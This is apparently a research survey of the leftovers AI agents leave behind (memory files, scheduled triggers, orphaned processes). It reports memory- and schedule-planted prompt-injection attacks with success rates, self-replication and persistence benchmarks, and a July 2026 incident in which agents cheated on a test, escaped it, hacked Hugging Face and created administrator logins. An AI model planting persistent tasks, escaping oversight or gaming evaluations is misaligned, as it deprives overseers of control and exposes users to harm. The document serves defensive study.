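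These limits apply only to the vendors' own schedulers. Lens agents still have a command line during scheduled runs, which is all Ana's agent needed to edit her cron list. Whether a scheduled agent could do the same depends on whether the machine has cron or a similar scheduler, and on the permissions of the account the agent runs under.

Vendors also differ in how they handle a scheduled run that reaches a step needing a person. ChatGPT pauses the task until the user reviews the action. Agent Mesh fails the run immediately because nobody is there to answer. Codex runs its automations without approval prompts wherever the organization's policy allows, and relies on limits to the files, networks and commands they can reach. In Claude Code's cloud tasks, a second model normally allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval, and the run stops for a person if that model keeps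 blocking actions. A ban on unsupervised action might treat these four approaches very differently, even though all of them count as "unattended".

### When a schedule ends

One-off jobs in OpenClaw, Lens, and Anthropic's cloud and desktop app delete themselves or switch off after they run. Recurring jobs are more likely to stay.

| Product | End date for a recurring job | What else can stop it |
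|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in a session | Seven days after creation | Closing the session; the model can end a loop that it paces itself |
| Claude Code, in the cloud | None documented | 72 hours without GitHub access, or a paused subscription |
| ChatGPT | Optional, with a "Never end" setting | Inactivity, or deleting the chat; monitoring tasks can have an end condition |
| Microsoft's SRE agent | Optional | An optional limit on the number of runs |
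| Hermes | None documented | The job can remove itself |
| Lens | None; the job stays until someone removes it | A spending limit skips runs but keeps the job |
| Agent Mesh | None documented | Ten failed runs in a row |

Only Claude Code's session scheduler ends every recurring job by default, and Anthropic directs users who want a job to last longer to its cloud or desktop tasks. ChatGPT instead limits how many tasks can be active at once, from 3 on the free plan to 15 on the most expensive plans. This limit stops tasks from piling up, but any one of them can go on indefinitely.

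Deleting a schedule may also leave a file behind. When a user deletes a task in Anthropic's desktop app, the file with the task's prompt stays on the disk. Without the schedule, that file is only stored data, like the code of Ana's script after the reboot.

A scheduled job can outlive its purpose, but it is hard to measure how often this happens. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* describes a hypothetical user who asks for a reminder every Tuesday to check a software connection. Six months later the user has changed teams and the connection is obsolete, but the job still fires, using a dead access key to post to a closed channel. The article also gives figures on former employees' access tokens, but these concern a related problem and don't measure how many agent-made schedules are out of date. Anthropic's seven-day limit on forgotten loops is better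 evidence that vendors take the problem seriously.

Some of the other safeguards respond to failed runs. Agent Mesh pauses a job after ten failed runs in a row, and Hermes suggests fixing, pausing or removing one after three. Either might catch the Tuesday reminder, since its key no longer works. But they would miss Ana's cron job because its runs still succeed. It looks up the fare every hour, even though the train has already left.

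## Does a planted instruction do more harm in memory or on a schedule?

An attacker who gets a malicious email in front of an agent can try to make it save a false memory or add a task to its heartbeat checklist. Xu and colleagues built CarryoverBench, a test that compares the two on the same agents. It has 12 everyday scenarios, such as banking, travel booking and price tracking, and 101 attacks. In 35 of the attacks, the agent does the harm in the same session that it reads the planted text. In another 30, it first has to add a task to its heartbeat checklist, and in the other 36, it first has to write to its memory file. None of the attacks leaves a program running, so the test covers only two of the three kinds of leftover.

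The researchers ran agents with each of five models on Nanobot, a small open-source runtime similar to OpenClaw. After the planting session, they opened five more sessions, each with a fresh agent that had the saved files but none of the earlier conversation. For a scheduled attack, each new session was a heartbeat with no user request. For a memory attack, a simulated user made a follow-up request that fit the scenario and did not mention the memory file.

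A program then searched the agent's tool calls for the attacker's address or a similar marker. This search misses some successful attacks, for example when the agent puts stolen data in the body of a message. Xu and colleagues therefore advise using the rates to compare models, not to estimate how vulnerable each one is.

### Planting and firing

An instruction fires when an agent carries it out in a later session. To get that far, the attacker has to fool the agent twice, so the success rate is a product:

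P(success) = P(planted) × P(fires given planted)

For example, GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, saved the planted memory in 25 percent of attempts. Of those memories, 44.4 percent fired at least once in the five later rounds, so the attack succeeded in 11.1 percent of attempts. The percentages in this table are shares of all attempts, including those in which nothing was planted.

| Model | Schedule: planted | Schedule: fired, per round | Schedule: fired at least once | Memory: planted | Memory: fired, per round | Memory: fired at least once |
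|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 70–76.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 38.9–47.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 50–56.7% | 56.7% | 47.2% | 30.6–36.1% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5 | 40% | 33.3–36.7% | 40% | 25% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 22.2% | 16.7–22.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 0–3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The schedule was the better route for an attacker with Gemini, GLM-5 and Qwen, while memory was better with GPT-5.4 and Claude. The result for the last two rests on very few cases, since GPT-5.4 accepted one scheduled task out of 30 and Claude accepted three. The 95 percent intervals for GPT-5.4 also overlap, at 0 to 11 percent for the schedule and 0 to 18 percent for memory.

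The models differed less in what happened after planting. Across all five models, 58 of the 62 planted tasks fired at least once, compared with 48 of the 61 planted memories. In an average round, about 85 percent of the planted tasks and about 68 percent of the planted memories fired. So a planted instruction was likely to fire from either place, but somewhat more likely from the schedule.

Xu and colleagues' summary of these conditional rates is less exact than their tables. They put the scheduled rate at about 100 percent for all five models, but Qwen's was 89 percent over five rounds and between 75 and 82 percent in any one round. They also give 17 percent as the lowest rate for memory, but the lowest in their tables is 44 percent, for GLM-5.

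Some of this obedience comes from Nanobot's prompts. The text introducing the memory file tells the model to apply saved preferences automatically, "no confirmation needed", and the heartbeat prompt tells it to execute each task exactly as specified. A runtime with more cautious prompts might get lower rates.

The rates did not fall steadily over the five rounds. GPT-5.4's planted memories fired every time, and Gemini's fired slightly more often at the end than at the start. Three of the scheduled series ended lower than they began, but only by one or two trials out of 30. The rates were stable partly because the saved file stayed the same and each new agent received nearly the same input. Real users do other things between the planting and the trigger. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports a test with up to five harmless question-answering tasks in that gap, and several of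 its attacks still had high success rates.

### What a planted memory needs from the user

A planted memory also needs the right kind of request to fire. Xu and colleagues tested this with GLM-5 and Qwen by copying each poisoned workspace four times and giving each copy a different request. Of the 34 planted memories, 20 fired when the user repeated the original request, and 20 fired when the user reworded it. None fired when the user asked for something different in the same domain or made an unrelated request. With zero out of 34, the true rate could still be as high as about 8 percent, but a memory planted during a shopping task would probably stay dormant until the user went shopping again.

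The planting stage of this check also shows how much the results vary between runs. With the same attacks, GLM-5 saved 6 of the 36 memories, down from 9 in the main test, and Qwen saved 28, up from 24.

The user's presence may matter too. In the logs, GLM-5 never identified a planted memory as suspicious. It hesitated when it was about to send something to an unfamiliar address, and then either asked the user or dropped the action. In one case it told the user it could not publish social media posts, although it had published two in the previous session, so the user's legitimate posts did not go out either. During a heartbeat there was nobody to ask, and about 92 percent of its planted tasks fired in most rounds. Xu and colleagues infer from the logs that GLM-5's caution depends on having a person in the session. They did not test this separately, but it is a reason to worry more about triggers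 than about files.

Qwen's reasoning mode had a similarly uneven effect. With reasoning on, the model acted on fewer of its planted memories and accepted fewer scheduled tasks, but it still acted on almost all the tasks it accepted.

### Three warnings in text

Xu and colleagues tried three defences on Qwen, GLM-5 and Claude, all of which consist of extra text for the model.

The first was a set of safety principles in the agent's standing instructions, including one against changing anything that affects future sessions unless the user asks for it. It worked very well for two of the models. GLM-5's planting rate fell from 40 to 3.3 percent on the schedule and from 25 to 2.8 percent in memory, and Claude's fell to zero in both. Claude's score on ordinary tasks also dropped, from 87.9 to 78.6 percent. With Qwen, the success rate of memory attacks rose instead, from 52.8 to 72.2 percent.

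The second defence was to tell the agent that it could edit its memory file and heartbeat checklist, delete entries and decline to follow them. No agent deleted or changed a planted entry in the later rounds. Planting did become rarer, because the agents more often declined the instruction when they first met it. For Qwen's scheduled tasks, for example, the planting rate fell from 93.3 to 70 percent.

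In the third, the runtime wrapped both files in a label that marked them as untrusted data. The planting rate across the two channels fell from 78.8 to 56.1 percent with Qwen and from 16.7 to 3 percent with Claude. The drop is a little odd, because the runtime labels only files that already have content, so an agent writing its first entry would not have seen the label. Some of the drop may be variation between runs. The rate at which planted tasks fired hardly changed, except with GLM-5, which fired 5 of 8 compared with all 12 before. A rerun without the label showed a similar dip.

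These defences probably did so little at the firing stage because the warning and the planted instruction both reach the model as text. Xu and colleagues suggest controls outside the model, such as limits on what one session may write for later sessions and on which addresses an agent may contact. The most successful defence in *Trojan Hippo Bench* was a control of this kind, which blocked email whenever a session had retrieved a tainted memory.

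### Other runtimes and other attacks

Xu and colleagues repeated the 36 memory attacks on Hermes with four of the models. The success rate fell from 52.8 to 27.8 percent for Qwen, from 22.2 to 5.6 for Claude, from 11.1 to 8.3 for GLM-5 and from 8.3 to 2.8 for GPT-5.4. Hermes's own defences don't explain the drop. Its scanner matched none of the 89 files that carried attacks, and its periodic memory review never removed an entry.

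Claude saved 8 planted memories on Nanobot and 7 on Hermes. All 8 fired on Nanobot but only 2 of the 7 fired on Hermes, so a planted instruction does not always fire almost automatically once it is saved. On Hermes, the share of Qwen's planted memories that fired also fell from 67 percent in the first round to 33 percent in the fifth, because agents found messages they had sent in earlier rounds and concluded that the job was done.

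This replication did not include the scheduled attacks, because Hermes has a different kind of scheduler and the attacks would have needed rewriting. The comparison between schedule and memory therefore comes from Nanobot alone.

Two other studies support the finding that planted memories often take effect. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model. When an agent had saved a planted rule that applied to a later task, it made the attacker's choice in 59 to 76 percent of trials. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw itself, running the same Claude model that Xu and colleagues used. Their memory attacks succeeded in 97 of 120 trials (80.8 percent), compared with 22.2 percent in CarryoverBench. The planting rate evidently depends on the attack and the runtime as well as the model.

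In half of the trials by Ma and colleagues, a heartbeat started the session in which the agent read the malicious content, and in the other half a user did. The attack succeeded about as often with the heartbeat (47 of 60 trials) as with the user (50 of 60). Either way, the instruction went into memory and stayed there until a later request, so these trials do not measure instructions that fire on a schedule. They do show that a heartbeat can help plant a memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes how text that an agent meets during a heartbeat enters the session it shares with its user, and how the agent may later save that text.

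Newer models may well accept fewer planted instructions. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.4, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its latest models have already saturated commonly used robustness tests, although OpenAI still trained an automated attacker to look for more weaknesses.

### Firings in a day

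The largest difference between the two channels is how often each gets a chance to fire. Suppose that a GLM-5 agent wakes every 30 minutes and that a planted task runs at every wake-up. In most rounds, GLM-5 fired in 11 of the 30 scheduled trials, or 36.7 percent. The expected number of firings for each attempted attack is then

48 wake-ups × 0.367 ≈ 17.6 a day.

In memory, GLM-5 fired in 4 of 36 trials per round, or 11.1 percent. If the user opens one relevant session a day, the expected number is

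1 session × 0.111 ≈ 0.11 a day.

The scheduled figure is about 158 times higher. The number of opportunities accounts for a factor of 48, and the firing rates for only 3.3. GLM-5 is the most extreme case. With first-round rates, the same calculation gives ratios of about 19 for GPT-5.4, 29 for Claude, 83 for Qwen and 89 for Gemini.

This assumes that rates from five rounds hold for a whole day, although five wake-ups cover only two and a half hours at this interval. It also assumes that nobody notices the task and that the agent never decides the work is finished, as some did on Hermes. The "relevant" session has to closely repeat the original request. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the numbers change considerably. At the hourly interval that OpenClaw uses with some logins, the scheduled task would fire 8.8 times a day, half as often. Limiting heartbeats to the hours between 9 a.m.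 and 10 p.m. would leave 26 wake-ups and about 9.5 firings. A weekly planted task would fire about 0.05 times a day, less often than the instruction in memory.

The average also combines very different outcomes. Nothing was planted in 18 of GLM-5's 30 scheduled trials, so there would be no firings, while in the other 12 there would be about 44 a day.

How much worse 44 firings are than one depends on what the instruction does. If it forwards the user's newest documents, each firing can do fresh damage. If it steals a password, the first firing does most of the harm, and the better measure is the chance that the instruction fires at least once. For GLM-5, that chance was 40 percent on the schedule and 11.1 percent in memory, a ratio of less than four. For Claude, it was 10 percent on the schedule and 22.2 percent in memory, so memory appeared to be the greater risk for a single theft, though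 the numbers are small.

If Ana's overzealous agent put a badly chosen task on its own heartbeat checklist, the task would come up 48 times a day with no attacker involved. CarryoverBench measures how readily agents save instructions from outsiders, so its planting rates can't be used to estimate how often an agent would create such a task on its own.

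## What does a running process add, and how long does it last?

Ana's looping script did the same job as her cron job, but Wednesday's reboot ended only the script. While it lasts, a running process has several things that a file or a schedule lacks, even though ending at a reboot makes it look like the weakest of the three leftovers.

### What a process has while it runs

A running script can keep data in memory between checks. Ana's script can hold the last fare and compare it with the next one ten minutes later. But cron starts a new copy of its program every hour, and that copy has no record of the previous lookup unless the program saved one to a file.

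A process can also stay logged in. If the script logged in to the railway's website on Monday, it can keep using that login until the website ends it. The cron job has to log in again each hour, so it needs a password or token saved on the disk. If Ana deleted it on Monday night, the cron job would fail at its next login, but the script might keep working.

A running process can also react faster. Cron checks its list once a minute, whereas a process with an open connection can respond to a message in a fraction of a second. A webhook is just as quick, but only because a server process is already running at its address.

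A process takes up memory for as long as it exists. In *MemMux*, Muku (2026) ran three Claude Code sessions side by side and measured about 290 MiB (roughly 300 megabytes) of memory for each. A script waiting between lookups uses almost no processor time but still occupies memory, and if it is on a rented server, someone is paying for the server. On a laptop, a handful of agents can fill the memory, and the operating system may then kill a process in the middle of its work.

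### Scripts, servers and agent loops

Many of the processes that agents start contain no model. For example, a coding agent that builds a website usually starts a development server, a program that shows the unfinished site in a browser. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that runs such servers in the background and can list them with their status and running time. A server left running after the session keeps serving the same pages, but it can't take on a new task because its code does only one thing.

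In a live agent loop, a model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Some products keep such loops running on purpose. According to Anthropic's *agent view* documentation, a Claude Code session started from agent view keeps running after the user closes that screen.

An agent loop also uses more compute. If Ana's agent had left a loop that called a model every time it checked the one ticket, the loop would have made at least 144 calls a day. At 5,000 tokens a call, that is at least 720,000 tokens a day.

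Most agent loops also depend on a second computer. The runtime may be on Ana's laptop, but the model is usually on its maker's servers, and if those servers stop answering, the loop can't choose another step. The looping script would not notice. So the company that runs a model can stop every agent that uses it there, wherever the runtimes are, but this has no effect on the plain programs those agents have left behind. (Nor does it stop an agent whose model runs on a machine the company doesn't control.)

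### Parents, children and orphans

When one program starts another, the operating system records the first as the parent and the second as the child. A coding agent quickly builds up a tree of these processes. Its runtime starts a shell, the shell starts a test runner, and the test runner may start a browser.

Ending a parent process does not automatically end its children. On Linux and similar systems, a child that outlives its parent becomes an orphan, and the system usually makes it a child of init, the first process started on the machine. Muku points out that the process tree then no longer connects the orphan to the agent it came from. Cleanup software therefore has to signal the whole tree while the parent is still running, or keep its own record of the children.

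Another method uses process groups, which let one signal reach many related processes. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* stops a background command by signalling the whole group to exit, waiting five seconds and then killing any processes that remain. This works for child processes that stay in the group, but a program can leave its group, and some background services are designed to do so.

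Muku tested abrupt stops on three real Claude Code agents by killing only the top process of each while they were working. Three other processes stayed alive and held 525 MiB of memory, half of what the agents had been using. Nothing was left when a terminal manager called tmux or Muku's own program stopped the agents, or in another run where all the sessions finished normally. In this test, the orphaned processes came from the way the agents were stopped.

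Orphans can also build up without anyone killing a process. Fazioli (2026), in *Lancetta how-to #6*, reports 28 leftover processes on one Mac, holding 2.68 gigabytes. They belonged to 14 process trees started by OpenAI's Codex, 12 of which served folders that no longer existed. The oldest had been running for 32 hours. The program at the top of each tree had no idle time limit, and deleting a project's folder before the session ended also deleted the information needed to shut the tree down. After a cleanup, 4 processes and 436 megabytes remained. The explanation is specific enough to be believable, though the report covers only one machine and Fazioli makes the cleanup tool.

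Users of other products describe similar faults. A reply in *Possible memory leak with test command?*, on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes the agent's background processes not shutting down properly after a session as a known issue. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user who had closed the editor found test runs still using the processor heavily. A user of Google's Antigravity reported in *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends* that helper programs, which connect the agent to databases and other services, piled up with every conversation until memory ran out. These complaints don't show how often such faults occur, and the companies may have fixed some since.

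Most of these leftovers are test runners and helper programs with no model inside, so they waste memory and may do little else. *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* describes a different kind of leftover. Each sub-agent (an agent that the main agent starts for part of the job) appeared as a full Claude Code process, and when the user ran Claude Code inside Cursor, these processes did not end. Such a leftover has a complete runtime, though it may be idle.

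An orphaned process could last for weeks on a laptop that its owner puts to sleep but never restarts, and for months on a server. A reboot ends it, but a start-up service or scheduled job can launch the same program again.

### What "cancel" reaches

Most people who want to stop an agent press a cancel button and never check the list of running processes. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested what cancelling does in six frameworks, which are kits for building agents. Without using a model, a small program started a slow tool, cancelled the run and recorded whether the tool's action still took place after the framework had reported the cancellation. The action still took place in all six frameworks, in at least one ordinary configuration of each.

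In the five Python frameworks, cancelling did not stop the action when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework could not interrupt. If the tool was written to hand control back at regular points, cancellation worked in the three frameworks where Khan tried it. In the sixth framework, which uses JavaScript, even a tool written that way completed its action. A user who presses "cancel" cannot tell which kind of tool is running.

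Time limits had similar problems. In three of the frameworks, the action took place after the deadline had passed and the program had reported a timeout. OpenAI's kit rejects a time limit for any tool it can't interrupt, so the developer at least knows that the limit wouldn't work.

Khan ranks late cancellation below failures of approval, where an action goes ahead while a person is still deciding, because it usually involves only one action already in progress. A single action can still do harm if it is a payment, but late cancellation is a smaller problem than an orphaned script, which can keep acting for days.

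Cancelling is harder when several agents share the work. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in four common systems.

| System | What the operator can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, a protocol for agents that give each other work | One task at a time, with no command to cancel them all | The task itself, because success "is not guaranteed" |
| AutoGen | One run, or the whole runtime | Tools that can't be interrupted, and the current message |
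| CrewAI | Nothing directly; it has limits on time and number of steps | The run, until it finishes or reaches a limit |
| Semantic Kernel | One group of agents, or the whole runtime | Agents that have already received a message |

Taking away an agent's login doesn't solve this either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking a token doesn't stop work that a service has already accepted under it, or any sub-agents and triggers that came from the original permission. It proposes treating a task as over only when all of these have ended.

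Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action has to pass through. After a cancellation, it refuses whatever the cancelled run submits, and it blocked every violation in the tests on all six frameworks. This works only if no action can bypass the program. An orphaned script that writes directly to the disk would bypass it, so someone would still have to find and kill the script.

### Could an agent keep itself running?

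The leftovers described so far were accidents. Researchers have also tested whether an agent could deliberately keep itself running, by arranging its own restart or by copying itself to other machines.

In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude. The work came from ARC Evals, a team that later became the testing organization METR. One task was to make sure that the agent's runtime would restart within five minutes if the server rebooted or the program quit. The Claude agent installed cron and added a job to run every five minutes, which was a sensible start. It then guessed the runtime's location wrongly and, to test its work, issued a command that would have killed the very program it was supposed to protect. (The real runtime was on another machine, so the agent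 survived its own test.)

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that all four agents were far from being able to copy themselves and keep running outside a test environment. The restart task is very weak evidence about today's agents. Hermes now has an ordinary installation option to start at boot.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence. Persistence here means keeping access to the new computers and staying out of human control for extended periods, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of the subject. Ana's forgotten notes file would not count. One persistence task is to build a system for controlling a network of machines remotely.

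RepliBench has 20 families of tasks and 86 individual tasks, although the institute's summary also gives the figure as 65. The best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 families on the hardest versions. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity checks and were weak at setting up a robust, lasting deployment of an agent from scratch. The institute expected quick improvement. Because RepliBench scores these steps separately, we could not infer from a high score how long a copy could survive while people were trying to remove it.

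Later results are less detailed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in tests from the third quarter of 2025 that several of the abilities were improving, but only in simplified, controlled settings. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still said that researchers had shown persistence against shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a harder test, in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down services while the agent tries to keep its own available. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had reported chains of copies across machines in different parts of the world.

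The October review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) nonetheless calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". It compares RepliBench with another 2025 study that had more positive results, and finds that neither shows an agent replicating for a sustained period without human help against realistic obstacles. That reading is fair, but both studies tested models now well behind the best ones. It is not yet known how long a current agent could keep itself running against determined opposition.

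### What kept running in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on an internal cybersecurity test escaped it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They left a plain script running on Hugging Face's servers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, on 11 July an agent used a security flaw to start a Python script on the servers. Every five seconds, the script fetched a file of commands from a public dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the results. It contained no model and made no choices. The agents wrote its commands from elsewhere. If all of them had stopped, the script could have kept checking the file, but it would have found no new commands.

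Other leftovers took effect after an agent had ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes automated "trip-wires" that agents set up to learn how the test was scored. When an agent submitted its answer, its trip-wire activated and sent information to the agents' shared message board, even though that agent was no longer running.

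The attack on Hugging Face wound down before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including the runs of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to respond to agents that were still active inside its own systems. Within the first hours of 20 July, staff had terminated six groups of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards. By 23 July they reported that all work involving the family of models involved had stopped, and on 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.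 The last shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI controlled the machines and the models.

Killing processes would not have been enough. On 19 July, agents using a different model in a separate test found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to make a new administrator login. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program running on the target because they could make new logins whenever they needed them. The agents that read these files were running because OpenAI had started them, but in a system where a company is constantly starting new agents, one may soon read whatever earlier agents have stored.

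## Do the three kinds form a scale, and where do they run together?

Ana's notes file has only content, her cron job also has an event that starts it, and her looping script is already running. This suggests a scale with stored data at the bottom, dormant triggers in the middle and running processes at the top. The scale works for ranking leftovers by how soon they can act. Other criteria give other orders, and some leftovers have no fixed place on the scale.

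### Speed, survival, discovery and removal

The script is the quickest, because a running process can react almost at once, while cron has to wait for its next check. Vendors' schedulers are often slower still. Anthropic lets a cloud task repeat at most once an hour. Inside an open session, Claude Code starts most recurring jobs late, by up to half the interval between runs and never more than thirty minutes, so that its users' jobs don't all reach the servers at once. The notes file has no set speed, because it has no effect until something reads it, which may never happen.

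Wednesday's reboot reversed this order, because it ended the script and left the other two.

The cron job is the easiest to find, because cron keeps a list of jobs and one command prints it. Systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, has a more helpful list. According to its manual page, *systemctl(1)*, one command shows every loaded timer and the service it starts, in order of when each timer will next run. A list of processes is just as easy to get but harder to read, because it can run to hundreds of lines and an orphaned process no longer shows which agent it came from. No command lists the notes that some future agent might act on.

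The script is also the easiest to get rid of, since restarting the laptop ends it even if the owner doesn't know it exists. The cron line stays until somebody finds and deletes it. The notes file is no harder to delete, but its contents may have been copied elsewhere by then, as later sessions copied the planted text in the *MemoryDojo* tests.

Here are the ranks for Ana's laptop, where 1 is the most troublesome:

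| Measure | Notes file | Hourly cron job | Looping script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts soonest | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Survives a reboot | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) | 3 |
| Hardest to find | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hardest to remove for good | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Adding up the ranks would make the notes file the most troublesome of the three, because three of the four measures are about how long a leftover lasts and only one is about what it can do in the meantime. But the file can do nothing on its own, so however long it lasts, it is a problem only if something is going to act on it.

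### The six levels in SOCK

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, September 2025) places persistence on a single scale of six levels, only three of which have tasks. The benchmark tests whether an agent can copy itself and keep the copy going.

| Level | Persistence | What the agent has to do in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None beyond the life of the parent process | Copy its own code, start a child process, or copy its code to a neighbouring container |
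| 1 | A hidden process or background service | Start a hidden process that keeps running after the action that created it |
| 2 | Scheduled relaunch by cron, systemd or a similar scheduler | Install a job that relaunches the agent or a harmless script |
| 3 | Deep system integration and automatic restart | No task |
| 4 | Persistence in the kernel, the core of the operating system | No task |
| 5 | Persistence in the hardware, or in the hypervisor that runs virtual machines | No task |

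Surprisingly, a scheduled job ranks above a process that is already running. Raizada and colleagues describe the higher levels as harder to achieve, more useful for lasting replication and more likely to be detected. They don't argue for each step, but each level can survive something that ends the one below. A level 0 child process may end when its parent does. The hidden process at level 1 outlasts its parent, but a reboot ends it. The scheduled job at level 2 starts again after a reboot. Code in the kernel can survive the deletion of every ordinary scheduled job, and code in the hardware can survive a fresh installation of the operating system.

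This scale doesn't really cover stored data. An agent that copies its own code into a folder gets level 0, although the copy may still be there next year. That makes sense in a benchmark of self-replication, where only continued execution counts, but the levels can't be used to rank notes files or memory entries.

The point about detection is plausible for the lower levels, because a cron line appears in a short list, while an inspector has to pick a hidden process out of a long list. It is less convincing for the higher levels, because although breaking into the kernel may set off alarms, attackers put software there largely to avoid being seen afterwards.

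The model scores are out of date and are very weak evidence of what agents can do now. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted five tasks each and completed 26 of the 40. Three of the eight completed all five, so they must have installed the scheduled job. No task went past persistence level 2, so no model could get past it. The headline score also combines success with speed, stealth and use of resources, and a model that passed two tasks tied for first place with one that passed all five.

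### Files that become active without changing

Which kind a leftover belongs to can depend on settings elsewhere. While OpenClaw's heartbeat timer is on, its checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, is part of a dormant trigger. If Ana sets the interval to `0m`, the timer stops and, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, ordinary sessions also stop loading the file. The file is then only stored data, even though its contents haven't changed.

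Conversely, if OpenClaw has been skipping the checklist because it counts as empty, adding one word after a bullet is enough to make it run the model again at the next tick.

Claude Code has a similar file, `loop.md`, which replaces the default prompt only when the user starts a loop without typing a prompt. Edits take effect at the next round, so anyone who can write to the file can redirect such a loop while it is running.

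Whether a scheduled job runs can also depend on where its file is. In some configurations, Claude Code saves scheduled jobs in a file in the project's folder. Anthropic warns that if someone copies this file to another folder, sessions there will list the jobs but not run them. So an inspector could read a valid schedule in the copied file and see the same jobs in Claude Code's own list, even though those sessions will never run them.

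Ordinary software has files like these too, and attackers use them. MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution* (2020), an entry in the American non-profit's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, includes malware called UPSTYLE, which writes a small configuration file whose text begins with the word `import`. Software that reads the file treats this text as a command, so the malware's code runs whenever another program refers to the item the malware has modified.

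A file can sometimes act as a trigger whatever it contains. Systemd can watch a folder and start a service when a certain file exists or when the folder is no longer empty. An agent that saved its notes in that folder would start the service.

### Loops and chains

Ana's looping script is a process, but it acts as a trigger because it spends nearly all its time waiting for a condition. Cron works in much the same way, waking every minute to check its lists. In practice, they differ because cron is a shared loop that the operating system restarts at boot, while nobody restarts Ana's private one.

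The same request can produce a dormant trigger or a running process. If a user asks Claude Code to keep checking something and gives no interval, the model may schedule its own wake-ups, or it may start a background script that sends each line of its output back to the session. The user might not notice which it did. MITRE's *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of Scheduled Task/Job Abuse* (2025) covers both in its guidance for containers, the walled-off environments in which many cloud programs run, recommending that defenders look for unusual "cron or sleep loops".

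A one-off job may end by scheduling its successor, so it isn't always the mildest sort of trigger. Claude Code's self-paced loops work this way, and the list of scheduled tasks shows each pending wake-up as a one-shot task. Somebody who looked at the list might see a single job due at 2:20, with no sign that forty had run before it. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) gives a malicious example, Lokibot, part of which sets a timer for its own next execution.

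Chains of this kind break more easily than recurring jobs because every link has to work. A self-paced loop in a Claude Code background session stops if the session has crashed by the time the next wake-up is due. Resuming an ordinary session that has ended restores any unexpired recurring jobs, but not a self-paced loop.

### Programs that stop and come back

With serverless computing, a customer uploads a function and a cloud company runs it only when an event calls for it. Between calls, none of the customer's code needs to be running. *Serverless Execution* (2024), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes how an attacker could upload a function that gives a user's account an extra set of login credentials, then add a rule that calls the function whenever someone creates a new user. This is a dormant trigger, but the program that watches for the event belongs to AWS.

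Workflow engines are harder to place. They let one long program stop for hours or months and then carry on. Suppose Ana's agent wrote the price watch as a *durable function*, AWS's version of such a program, to look up the fare, wait an hour and repeat. According to AWS's *Basic concepts*, at each wait the service saves a log of the completed steps and stops the program. When the hour is up, it restarts the program from the first line but uses the stored result for every step already in the log. At the fiftieth lookup, the program would run through forty-nine stored fares without contacting the railway and then make one real request.

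Such a program can last up to a year, but the default limit is 24 hours, so Ana's watch would end on Tuesday unless the agent had raised that limit. AWS then keeps the log for 14 days by default. AWS's *Lambda durable functions* recommends the service for AI workflows, among other uses, partly because customers pay nothing for computing while a program waits.

To its programmer, a durable function looks like one continuous process whose variables keep their values all week. During a wait, though, there is only a stored log and an arrangement to start the program again. An inspector who looked for a running process at five past two would find none, and an inspector who found the log might mistake it for a record of finished work.

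Paused machines can be an exception to the rule that processes do not survive a shutdown. E2B, which rents out sandboxes (isolated computers on which agents can work), saves a paused sandbox's memory as well as its disk, so programs that were running when the customer paused it continue when it resumes. E2B never deletes paused sandboxes automatically, so Ana's script could stay paused until March and then resume checking fares for a train that left in December. If the customer chooses to save only the disk, E2B reboots the sandbox when it resumes, and the script is no longer running, just as on Ana's laptop.

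E2B also lets customers start any number of new sandboxes from a single snapshot, each in exactly the same state, so one forgotten script could end up running in fifty sandboxes. Novita AI has an option to resume a paused sandbox when it detects activity, so a person may not need to restart it. With that option on, the saved sandbox is part of a trigger.

### Copied model weights

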